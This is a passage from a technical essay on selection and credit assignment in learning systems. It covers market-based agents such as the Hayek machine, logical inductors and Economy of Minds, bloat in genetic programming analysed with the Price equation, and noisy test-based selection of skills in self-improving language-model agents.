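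The payment scheme also restricts which programs can survive. A component makes a profit only if its successors, on average, bid more than it did, so bids have to rise along the chain. A human programmer might give a high bid to a rule that must act first, such as a safety check, but that rule would go broke if rules with lower bids always followed it.

### Accurate beliefs, careful bets and saving

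A simpler market shows more precisely what selection by wealth rewards. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One component assigns heads a probability of 0.6 and another 0.5. They start with equal wealth, and in every round each splits all its wealth between heads and tails according to its probabilities. The winning bets share the whole pot in proportion to their size.

After heads, the ratio of the first component's wealth to the second's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After tails, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

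0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. After 200 rounds it has grown by about 4.03, so the accurate component is about 56 times as rich as the other. Luck still matters over this period. If the coin lands heads 110 times or fewer, which happens in about one run in twelve, the less accurate component is ahead.

These wealth shares change as the probabilities of hypotheses do under Bayes' rule. Each component's share grows in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent treats the odds as its own belief about the coin, that belief moves towards 0.6 as the accurate component gains wealth.

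An accurate component can still go broke by betting too much. When the two components are equally rich, a share that pays 1 on heads costs 0.55. A small third component that also assigns heads a probability of 0.6 would maximise its expected profit by betting everything on heads, for an average gain of 9%. But it would lose everything the first time the coin landed tails, and its chance of lasting ten rounds is only 0.6%. The salon that discussed Baum's manifesto worried about such "agents with good insights but bad business sense".

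A component's wealth also depends on how much it saves. Suppose the accurate component spends 5% of its wealth each round and bets the rest, while the inaccurate one spends only 2%. The logarithm of the ratio now changes by 0.020 + ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ −0.011 per round, and after 200 rounds the inaccurate component is about nine times as rich as the accurate one. In a Hayek machine, the tax on instructions is a form of spending, so a component that calculates carefully but uses many instructions can lose to a cruder one that uses fewer. That may suit a designer who cares about running costs, but only if the tax matches the value of computing time.

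In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event. They assumed that total resources were bounded and that no trader would risk being left with nothing. Under these conditions, traders' long-run survival depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, which affects how much they save. Among equally patient traders, the market favours those with more accurate beliefs.

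The result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't make some bets. A trader who overrates the only available investment may save more because of this mistake, and so outlast a better-informed trader. The Hayek machine's market is incomplete in this sense, because a component can buy control but can't bet that another component has bid too much. A component that can detect that a popular tool fails on certain tasks earns nothing from this unless it can do those tasks better itself.

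### Logical inductors: a market that sets beliefs

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed a market with bets on every statement in a formal language. They wanted a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory treats a reasoner as certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so it cannot represent doubt about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

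In their market, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each *trader* is a procedure that uses the history of prices to place buy and sell orders every day. The time it takes to compute its orders can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover keeps publishing proofs.

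A trader exploits the market if its net worth, under all the valuations that the proofs so far allow, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents each time, risking only what it spent before the proof appeared. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable (polynomial-time) trader can exploit the market, and a system of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, the choice of polynomial time is not crucial.

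Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm works through a list of all the traders, combines more of them each day into one large trader, and sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. For such prices to exist, the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "my price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would leave the trader with nothing to gain. If its orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

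Many properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs show that if a property failed, some trader could exploit the market. For instance, every price must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The prices also become logically consistent in the limit.

A logical inductor can also learn to assign good probabilities to statements before the theorem-prover settles them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this except by running it on each input. The inductor learns to give a high probability to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the program takes to run. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to give each one about a 10% probability of being a 7.

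A trader that notices different prices for a mathematical statement and its double negation can make money by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, without knowing what the statement means or whether it is true. The market thus rewards the trader for removing an inconsistency, a contribution that scoring individual predictions would miss.

The theory's guarantees mostly concern the distant future, with no computable bound on how long they take to apply, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also gives no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

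More importantly for an agent's designer, the criterion constrains beliefs but not goals, because it refers only to prices, trades and which statements are true. An agent built to cure a disease and one built to spread it could use the same logical inductor. Credit assignment is also much easier than in the Hayek machine, because a proof can settle a bet on a theorem regardless of what the agent does.

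### From beliefs to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that choosing whatever action has the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor fails because the inductor can be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the prices wrongly imply that an option has a low reward, so the agent never chooses it. A trader with better information can bet on what happens if the agent chooses the option, but that bet never pays out, so the mistake can persist.

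Sometimes choosing at random would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require it. They propose a market in which components compete to make decisions. Each component, which they call a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and makes its own estimate of the reward. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run:

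(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) must have a limit no greater than zero as the number of decisions T grows.

Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the record of those tests, Σ (reward − promise), must fall without limit.

An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its total wealth, whichever is less. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Suppose one hypothesis always promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, while a second promises and delivers 0.6. If the first starts with a wealth of 2, it falls to 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.5 over four rounds. In the fifth round it can bid only 0.5, so the second hypothesis outbids it and takes over.

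So that every hypothesis gets more chances, the auction also pays a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis number i in round n. Over time each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount, but the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero. If the boastful hypothesis is number 1 and needs another 0.1 to win again, it can afford a new test each time the number of rounds grows by about 10.5%. The wait is about 105 rounds after round 1,000 and about 105,000 after round 1,000,000. The allowance breaks Baum's rule against creating money, but the damage is limited because the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance.

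Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to earn at least as much on average as any option whose guaranteed payoff it can work out efficiently. The same holds for the average payoff of options whose payoffs are random, or only look random to a reasoner with limited computing power. But the agent must be slower than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and forecast the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis.

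When two of these agents play a game against each other, the theory allows many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, they can learn either to cooperate or to defect. The conditions guarantee only that each player gets at least as much as it could secure by choosing one fixed move against a hostile opponent.

The theory also covers only the reward from the current decision. If a choice brings a reward now but spoils the next ten decisions, the hypothesis behind it keeps its full profit. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different type of auction might link decisions, but they don't develop one.

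In his 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that a learner can't credit an action for a later reward without a model of how actions lead to rewards, or an assumption that takes the model's place. The Hayek machine relies on the assumption that later buyers can see the effects of a component's actions in the state it sells. If a component deletes a file that the agent won't need until next week, the next buyer may not notice and would then pay the full price.

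### An economy of language-model components

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) applied Baum's design to language models. Its components all use the same model with fixed parameters and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each component has one prompt that determines when it may act and another that specifies what it does. As in the Hayek machine, the eligible component with the highest bid takes control and pays the previous winner. But each component has a fixed bid, so it can't bid more when it is closer to a solution.

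A new component bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it is eligible, which guarantees it one trial. Components pay rent and go bankrupt when they run out of money. The system creates new components by mutating the prompts of rich ones and revising the prompts of failed ones to correct their mistakes.

Qi and colleagues deliberately restricted what each component could do. On mathematics problems they gave it only a short space for its answer, and on financial questions they gave it only one of four tools. They compared the results with other systems, including single agents without these restrictions:

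| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct | mean 43.9, best run 57.0 | single agent: 51.9 |
| Financial research, % correct | mean 52.5, best run 65.0 | single agent: 45.0 |
| Scientific research, % correct | mean 8.5, best run 20.0 | another self-improving system: mean 1.8, best run 5.0 |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | single agent: 43.1 |
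| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | mean 673, best run 657 | evolutionary coding agent: 930 |

The paper's headline figure for mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from the best run. The average run improved greatly on its starting point but did worse than the single agent. These runs used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The evidence is stronger for the financial task, where the average run also beat the single agent.

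Qi and colleagues tested the system on the financial task with different parts removed. Removing the auction lowered the mean from 52.5% to 48.0%. Removing mutated copies of rich components lowered it to 33.5%, and removing revised versions of failed ones lowered it to 26.0%. The way the system wrote new components therefore mattered more than the auction. Revising a failed component's prompt affects the transmission term of the Price equation and also weakens selection by wealth, because a bankrupt component can leave a successor.

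The system also has looser rules about money than Baum's. Each new component starts with a fixed sum, which the published procedure does not deduct from the parent's money. Baum and Durdanovic found that outside money destroyed cooperation in the Hayek machine. Qi and colleagues varied the rent and the size of the rewards, which lowered the mean score in mathematics by two to five points, but they did not test the effect of the starting sum.

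They prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation approaches the value of the best possible component. If that component can expect to earn 10, and newcomers outbid their competitors by at most 0.5, the bid ends up between 9.5 and 10. Components that bid too much go bankrupt, and good newcomers can outbid those that bid too little. But the theorem assumes that payoffs don't change over time, even though each component's income depends on the bids of other components, which come and go. It also assumes that the system always has some chance of writing a nearly optimal component, and the Hayek machine failed at this step on Rubik's cube.

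Even then, bankruptcy doesn't remove every useless component. Qi and colleagues point out that payments within a group cancel out, so a cartel can survive as long as the group doesn't lose money overall. Suppose P pays 5 for control, adds a meaningless mark and sells control to Q for 7. Q acts only when it finds the mark, and then earns a reward of 9. Both make a profit of 2, although Q's work doesn't require anything P does. A component that did Q's job without waiting for the mark could outbid P and break up the cartel, but the system would have to write that component first.

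## Genetic programming: programs that grow without getting better

In a cartel of components, a useless part survives because another part pays it. Useless parts can also build up without payments, as they do in *genetic programming*, a method of breeding computer programs that the Stanford computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s. It starts with a population of short random programs, scores each one on a set of test cases, and makes the next generation mostly from those with the best scores. After several generations, the programs often start to grow rapidly, although their scores barely improve.

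The programs are usually trees. The expression (x × x) + y is a tree of five nodes, with the plus sign at the top, the multiplication sign below it and three leaves, x, x and y. The expression (x − 1) × (y + 2) has seven nodes. *Subtree crossover* picks a node at random in each of two parents and swaps the *subtrees*, which are those nodes and everything below them. Swapping x × x in the first tree with 1 in the second gives 1 + y, with three nodes, and (x − (x × x)) × (y + 2), with nine.

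In genetic programming, each program is an agent and its subtrees are the components. Each program is scored as a whole, much as Muir scored whole cages of hens. Selection between programs therefore tends to remove subtrees that spoil the output, because programs containing them leave fewer offspring, but it does not act directly against subtrees that have no effect on the output.

Researchers in this field usually call the score "fitness". Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, notes that the word changed its meaning when the field borrowed it from biology, and reserves it for the rate at which a type actually contributes to the next generation. Here w is that rate and f is the score.

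### Growth without gain

Growth is often necessary, because the first random programs may be too short to solve the problem. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) therefore uses *bloat* only for growth that doesn't significantly improve the score. Bloated programs take more computing time to evolve and run, are hard to read, and may do badly on new data.

Much of the extra code is inert, meaning that it never runs or that its output makes no difference. In x + (y − y), for example, (y − y) is always zero. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, measured how much of a tree affects its output. Their procedure calculates the output of every subtree on the training data, then replaces subtrees that have matching outputs with the smallest of them. It would reduce x + (y − y) to x. On five benchmark datasets,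 the full trees often grew unchecked, while the simplified trees inside them were much smaller.

An inert subtree contributes nothing, since the program does equally well without it. It seems to spread by hitchhiking, and Walter Tackett showed in 1994 that useless code spreads in genetic programming by being attached to useful code. But hitchhiking alone doesn't explain why programs grow, because useful code could spread just as well with little inert code attached. Something must also favour programs with more inert code.

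### The size equation

The Price equation narrows down what that could be, if the trait is a program's size s, measured in nodes. In the crossover example, parents of five and seven nodes had offspring of three and nine, so the total stayed at twelve. Whatever one offspring gains, the other loses. If the system keeps only one of the two, the gains and losses still cancel on average, as long as crossover picks its points in the same way whichever parent comes first. The transmission term for size is then zero on average, which leaves only the selection term. If the chance of becoming a parent is also proportional to the score, f can replace w in that term:

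expected change in mean size = Cov(s, f)/mean f

Suppose a population has equal numbers of programs of three sizes:

| Size | Score | Share of population | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 20 | 5 | 33% | 42% |
| 30 | 5 | 33% | 42% |

The covariance of size with score is 10 and the mean score is 4, so mean size is expected to grow by 10/4 = 2.5 nodes, from 20 to 22.5. The largest programs score no better than the medium-sized ones, so all the growth comes from the low scores of the smallest programs.

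If no programs of new sizes appeared, this growth would stop at a mean of 25 nodes, once the 10-node programs had died out and the rest all had the same score. Bloat that lasts for hundreds of generations needs a steady supply of short programs that fail or long ones that succeed. Crossover can provide both, since it changes the spread of sizes even when it doesn't change the mean.

Poli and colleagues stress that any explanation of bloat has to agree with the equation, which doesn't explain bloat by itself. The equation rules out the idea that this kind of crossover lengthens programs directly. Mean size can rise only if selection favours longer programs over shorter ones, and the theories of bloat differ about why it does.

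### More long programs than short ones

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in the late 1990s that selection on the score is enough to make programs grow, because more long programs than short ones compute the same thing. In a language with only addition and the leaves x and 0, one tree of size 1 computes x, as do two of size 3 (x + 0 and 0 + x), 6 of size 5, 20 of size 7 and 70 of size 9. Once a population has stopped improving, most offspring that survive selection score as well as the best program so far. The population then drifts among different ways of writing the same solution, most of which are long.

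The argument holds only if good scores are about as common among long programs as among medium-sized ones, and there is evidence that they are. Among trees built only from NAND, a basic logical operation, the proportion that compute each function of three binary inputs approaches a limit as the trees get larger. Poli and colleagues list proofs of similar limits for several simple kinds of computer.

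Langdon and Poli also tested whether selection was necessary for growth. They evolved programs to guide a simulated ant along a trail of food, using mutation without crossover, and compared runs with and without selection on the score. They concluded that selection caused the growth. Banzhaf and Bakurov recount that Tackett had already found that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that there was no bloat when the score was ignored.

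### Inert code as protection

Another group of researchers thinks that inert code spreads because it protects the working code around it. Crossover is much more likely to damage a good program than to improve it. If a program has only ten working nodes, every crossover point falls in working code. If thirty inert nodes are added, only a quarter of the crossover points do. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring keep its score.

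This advantage first appears in the transmission term for score. Suppose half the population are 10-node programs with no inert code, and half are 30-node programs with 10 working nodes and 20 inert ones. Every program scores 10. Suppose also that crossover always swaps subtrees of equal size, so program sizes don't change, and that a swap in working code lowers a program's score to 4.

The two kinds have equal scores in the first round, so they breed equally and mean size stays at 20. Every offspring of a short program drops to a score of 4. Two thirds of the long programs' offspring stay at 10, so the average for offspring of long programs is 8. The transmission term for score is therefore −6 for the short programs and −2 for the long ones, an average of −4.

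In the second round, size and score are correlated, with a covariance of 20. The mean score is 6, so mean size is expected to grow by 20/6 ≈ 3.3 nodes. A difference in transmission in one round thus leads to a difference in selection in the next. This is how the theory can agree with the size equation, in which the transmission term for size is zero.

Good evidence supports the steps of this argument. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite several studies in which crossover and mutation made programs worse more often than better, and a large proportion of crossovers had no effect on the score. They also mention a possible parallel in biology, where some DNA that doesn't code for protein turned out to regulate genes. This is weak support, because regulating genes is different from absorbing damage.

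It is much harder to show that protection is the main cause. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protection theory in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat mainly to the distribution of scores across possible programs. The experiments that switched selection off can't distinguish the two theories, because protection also needs selection. If the score has no effect on breeding, a damaged program leaves as many offspring as an intact one. The small working trees that Banzhaf and Bakurov found inside large ones don't distinguish the theories either. Both predict such trees, since most long versions of a short solution are the solution plus padding.

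In Sober's terms, Langdon and Poli's theory implies selection *of* inert code, because most programs with a good score happen to contain it, while the protection theory implies selection *for* it, because it causes a program's descendants to survive. An experimenter could test between the two by allowing crossover only at working nodes, so that inert code no longer absorbed any damage. If programs still grew at the same rate, that would count against the protection theory.

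### Two more sources of growth

Terence Soule and James Foster pointed out that inert code tends to sit low in the tree, so inert subtrees are smaller than average. When crossover replaces one, the program keeps its score, and the new subtree is on average bigger. Offspring that keep their parents' scores are therefore larger, on average, than their parents. Offspring that lose a large subtree offset this growth in the average size, but they are more likely to have lost working code, and selection removes them.

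Poli and Stephen Dignum proposed a theory that explains bloat without relying on inert code. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, including single leaves, and these can't solve any problem of practical interest. Suppose four programs of 20 nodes produce offspring of 1, 19, 20 and 40 nodes. The mean size is still 20, but it rises to 26.3 when selection discards the single leaf. The next round of crossover makes more tiny programs, and the process repeats. Dignum and Poli confirmed their model of the size distribution in experiments. They also found that bloat was more severe when they let crossover spread the sizes out before selection began.

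All these effects can operate in the same run, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others. In 2008 Poli and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a single accepted theory, and Banzhaf and Bakurov's 2024 review still lists several explanations.

### Evolvability

Protection keeps offspring from getting worse, but a designer also needs some to improve. Altenberg calls this *evolvability*, the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any that exist. He used the Price equation to work out when an evolutionary algorithm has it.

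His version allows for two parents. Let F be any property of a program, and let φ be the average F among the offspring of a given pair. Then

new mean F = mean φ + Cov(φ, relative fitness of the pair)

Mean φ is what the population would produce if parents were paired at random without selection. A pair's relative fitness is the product of the two parents' fitnesses, each divided by the population mean. Altenberg makes the equation useful by setting F to 1 for programs that score above some threshold and 0 for the rest, so mean F is the share of the population above the threshold. If the threshold is the best score so far, the equation gives the rate at which the algorithm produces programs that exceed it.

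For example, suppose each program has one parent. Half the parents have a relative fitness of 1.5, and 3% of their offspring beat the record. The other half have a relative fitness of 0.5, and 1% of their offspring do. Without selection, the overall rate would be 2%. The covariance adds 0.5 percentage points, so the rate is 2.5%. If the two groups' rates were swapped, selection would lower the overall rate to 1.5%. The algorithm would then do worse than random search if programs written at random beat the record 2% of the time.

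Altenberg showed that an algorithm can beat random search only if its operators or its choice of parents carry some information about which programs score well. Selection helps only if fitter parents are more likely to produce exceptionally good offspring. He was criticising the common view that Holland's schema theorem explains why genetic algorithms find good solutions. The theorem proves that patterns shared by above-average individuals become more common. In Altenberg's counterexample, one possible individual scores highly and all the others have the same low score. If the population already contains the good one, selection will multiply it and its patterns, as the theorem predicts. But crossover will mostly turn it back into poor ones, and the search is no more likely to find anything new.

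Bloat can make a population look more evolvable than it is. If a program is almost entirely inert code, nearly all its offspring have exactly its score. The correlation between parents' and offspring's scores is then close to 1, but the chance that an offspring beats its parent is close to 0. Altenberg gives other counterexamples to using that correlation to measure how well an algorithm will do. Banzhaf and Bakurov also point out that inert code makes a solution harder both to spoil and to improve.

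*The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) applies the idea to subtrees, blocks of code that crossover can copy into a program. Blocks that more often improve the programs they are added to will proliferate inside them. Altenberg calls this tendency to improve programs a block's *constructional fitness*. It differs from the average score of the programs that already contain the block, because a block may be essential to those programs but harmful anywhere else. Constructional fitness depends on how later programs turn out, and some self-rewriting coding agents similarly score a version by its descendants.

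Altenberg also predicts that selection will favour innovative code early in a run and conservative code later. Suppose adding block X improves a program 30% of the time and ruins it otherwise, and an improved program leaves four copies while a ruined one leaves none. X then averages 1.2 copies. Block Y never changes anything and averages one copy, so X spreads faster. Later, when the programs are nearly as good as they will get, X might help only 5% of the time. It would then average 0.2 copies, and Y would take over. Inert code would therefore accumulate mostly after progress slows, which is when researchers observe bloat.

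### Limits and penalties

The obvious remedy is to limit program size. Many systems do this by checking each offspring and, if it is too big, putting an unaltered copy of a parent into the next generation instead. Poli and colleagues point out that this favours parents whose offspring often break the limit, because those parents are copied intact. The population then fills up with programs just under the limit. If the limit is on depth, the programs become bushy, with most branches reaching the maximum. If it is on the number of nodes, they become stringy. Systems can avoid the problem by giving oversized offspring a score of zero or by trying the crossover again.

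Deleting inert code during the run addresses the problem more directly, but Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012) report in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* that it can make the population settle too early on a mediocre solution.

Poli's *Tarpeian method* acts on selection. It randomly picks some longer-than-average programs and scores them zero without running them, which also saves computing time. The most common method, *parsimony pressure*, subtracts a penalty proportional to size, so that selection uses f − c × s, where f is a program's score and s is its size. Choosing c is difficult, because programs still bloat if it is too small, and selection favours tiny programs that do nothing useful if it is too large. A good value for one problem may be bad for another, and even a well-chosen constant gives only partial control, because the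 relation between size and score changes during a run.

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, rewrote the size equation to show its connection with Price's theorem and used it to calculate c. Replacing f with the penalised score gives

expected change in mean size = [Cov(s, f) − c × Var(s)] / (mean f − c × mean s)

The top line is zero when

c = Cov(s, f)/Var(s)

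This is the slope of a straight line fitted to score against size, so the penalty removes exactly the part of the score that such a line predicts. In the example with three sizes, the variance is 66.7 and c is 10/66.7 = 0.15:

| Size | Score | Penalty | Adjusted score | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 30 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 17% |

The covariance between size and adjusted score is zero, so the expected growth is zero and mean size stays at 20. The mean of the original score still rises from 4 to 4.5, just as it would without the penalty. The system has to recalculate c in every generation because the covariance and the variance both change.

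The same algebra lets the user choose any reachable target. To make mean size change by d, the system sets

c = [Cov(s, f) − d × mean f] / [Var(s) − d × mean s]

For one extra node in the example, c is (10 − 4)/(66.7 − 20), or about 0.129, and the mean rises to 21.

The method worked in experiments on the six-digit multiplexer, the same kind of problem that Wilson used to test XCS. Over 500 generations, Poli and McPhee held mean program size at 150 nodes in one set of runs and made it follow a wave between 100 and 200 in another. They also made it rise by one node per generation, and let it grow freely to 250 before holding it there. With the simple formula for zero growth, mean size never grew out of control but drifted a little, as expected, because the formula sets only the average change to zero and chance still affects which programs breed.

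### What the penalty leaves alone

Controlling size this well doesn't make the score a better measure of what the designer wants. If the test cases reward the wrong behaviour, a population with a constant mean size will still evolve that behaviour, but with fewer nodes. Controlling size also doesn't prevent *overfitting*, in which a program matches the accidents of its training data and fails on new data. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite research that found that bloat and overfitting are independent, so fixing one need not fix the other.

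The penalty can also block real progress. Suppose the three programs had scored 2, 5 and 8 because the problem needed more code. Then c would be 0.3 and the adjusted scores would all be −1. Adding a constant to make them positive would leave them equal, so selection would favour none of the programs. The mean score would stay at 5, whereas selection without a penalty would raise it to 6.2. The calculation uses only size and score, so it treats extra nodes the same whether they are padding or part of the solution. A designer who expects the solution to be long has to set a target that rises.

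For the same reason, the adjusted score is useful only for choosing parents. Poli and colleagues note that the system still needs the original score to recognise a solution and stop the run.

### Early libraries of modules

Saving a useful subtree under a name would let programs call it without evolving it again. In the early 1990s, Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack, then at Ohio State University, built a system that saves subtrees this way. One of its operators picks a subtree at random, stores it in a shared library as a new function, or *module*, and replaces it with a call to that function. Another operator reverses this step. Crossover can't alter the code inside a module, but it can copy the call into other programs.

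A module has no score of its own. It stays in the library as long as some program in the population calls it. This avoids the credit-assignment problem, but a useless module can survive because a good program calls it, just as a useless rule can survive in a good Pittsburgh rule set.

A module may also spread because its code is frozen, so crossover can't change it. Suppose a 30-node program contains an essential ten-node subtree. A random crossover point falls in that subtree a third of the time. Once a single call replaces the subtree, the program has 21 nodes and the chance drops to 1 in 21. The program gains this protection even if nothing else calls the module. The number of programs that contain a module is therefore poor evidence that it is reusable, because one successful program and its descendants could account for all of them.

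In Koza's *automatically defined functions*, each program carries its own function definitions and a main part that can call them, with no shared library. Crossover can change the functions as well as the main part, so both keep evolving. A function that returns zero can still survive in a good program, but one that stops working harms only the programs that inherit it. In a shared library whose modules can change, a bad edit to a popular module would harm every program that calls it. Angeline and Pollack avoided that risk by freezing the modules, which also meant the modules could never improve.

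## Skill libraries: when scores are too noisy to find the better skill

Many language-model agents score the parts they write, whereas Angeline and Pollack's modules had no scores of their own. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, so the agent can improve only by changing what surrounds the model. This includes its prompt (its standing instructions), its notes on past tasks, and its *skills*, which are short documents or pieces of code that explain how to do a kind of task. A *skill library* stores the skills that the agent writes from experience and retrieves for later tasks.

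To improve its skill library, a typical agent has a language model propose a change, attempts a set of tasks with it, and keeps the change if the score goes up. *WikiSkill* (2026), for example, tests each proposal on tasks set aside for testing and restores the previous skills if the proposal fails. Some agents also drop skills they rarely use, but the methods in this section mostly select skills by test score.

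A language model seldom attempts a task the same way twice, so the same skill can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They ran seven methods with six models on four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), for a total of 1,030 runs and more than two million test attempts. They hypothesize that these methods stall because the tests are too noisy to show which versions are better, even though the model does write some better ones.

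The methods require very different amounts of evidence. SkillOpt-Lite usually makes one edit per round and accepts it if the edited skill beats the current skill's score by at least two percentage points in a single pass over the test tasks. GEPA rewrites a whole prompt and first requires the new version to beat the old one on three training tasks. ReasoningBank keeps every note it writes.

### Good skills that the tests miss

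Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at selection, using Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands to a computer. They first asked whether the model writes any good skills. They had it write 100 skills from its attempts at ten tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Picking the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%, but the best of 100 scores would be above average by chance even if all the skills were equally good. Simulated pools of equal skills reached 58.4%, so real differences between the skills account for about 3.4 points.

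They also point to one skill that averaged 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the mean. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce such a lead. An average over 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, and the highest-scoring of 100 equally good skills would typically be 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or up to about 10 points.

Zeng and colleagues next asked whether tests can find the good skills. Using a second pool of 100 skills and 11 tasks, they gave each selection method one or two attempts per skill and measured the skill's quality from other attempts. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

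| Way of choosing | Picks the better of two skills | Share of accepted skills that were worse than no skill |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0% | 30.5% ± 14.0 |
| One test run | 49.7% ± 1.9 | 62.1% ± 42.9 |
| Two test runs, SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 59.4% ± 46.2 |
| Two test runs, GEPA's rule | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 31.6% ± 14.5 |
| Model judge, one skill at a time | 45.4% ± 4.5 | 39.9% ± 17.5 |
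| Model judge, two skills side by side | 49.0% ± 2.2 | 57.6% ± 23.3 |
| Model judge, with an error-analysis form | 46.9% ± 3.5 | 39.0% ± 15.6 |

The rank correlation between a skill's score in one test run and its quality was 0.054, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Harmful skills made up 62.1% of those accepted on one run, twice their share of the pool. But the interval around that 62.1% runs from about 19% to 100%, so it doesn't show that selection was worse than chance. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt, without seeing whether it had succeeded, did no better than the test runs, perhaps because a judge's errors add to the luck in the attempt it reads.

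These comparisons are harder than real use, where an agent adds up the results of many tasks. Zeng and colleagues chose between skills separately on each task, so each test run gave only a single pass or fail. Many pairs tied, and breaking the ties at random pulled the result towards 50%.

Their test of whole runs doesn't have this weakness. They took eight runs for each combination of two methods and two models, and re-tested every version the agent had adopted on the same 18 tasks, with eight attempts per task where the agent had made one. By the agents' own records, scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-testing the changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. All the runs of a method started from the same skill or prompt, but by the end their true quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

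### What a measured lead is worth

If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, a simple formula gives the true lead to expect from a measured one:

expected true lead = measured lead × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

A skill's expected true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by the score's *reliability*. If the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has one of 4.5 points, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4.5²) = 0.047, and a measured lead of 9 points means a true lead of about 0.4 points.

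The 1-point figure is only an illustration, but the 4.5-point figure is the highest noise that Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, for one pass over 53 tasks. The agents selected skills using 18 tasks. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, it would be about 7.7 points on 18 tasks, and the same lead of 9 would be worth 0.15.

Writing more candidates barely helps when reliability is this low. With the original figures, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would have a measured lead of about 8.2 points but a true lead of less than 0.4.

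*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the formula as a case of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict the result of selection. If a breeder chooses cocks and hens that each weigh 100 grams more than the average for their sex, and 30% of the variation in weight comes from genetic effects that parents pass on, their offspring should weigh 30 grams more than average. Hu and Tang checked the formula on agents that rewrite their own instructions, producing four versions at a time. With 16 test questions, the winning version's true lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model.

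When scores are unreliable, the covariance between fitness and contribution in the Price equation is close to zero. The agent still keeps some skills and discards others, but its choices are almost unrelated to how much the skills help. Biologists call this kind of change *drift*. The change in average contribution then depends mostly on the transmission term, which is negative if rewritten skills are usually worse than their originals.

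In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. The average effect of later rewrites ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a loss of 13.5.

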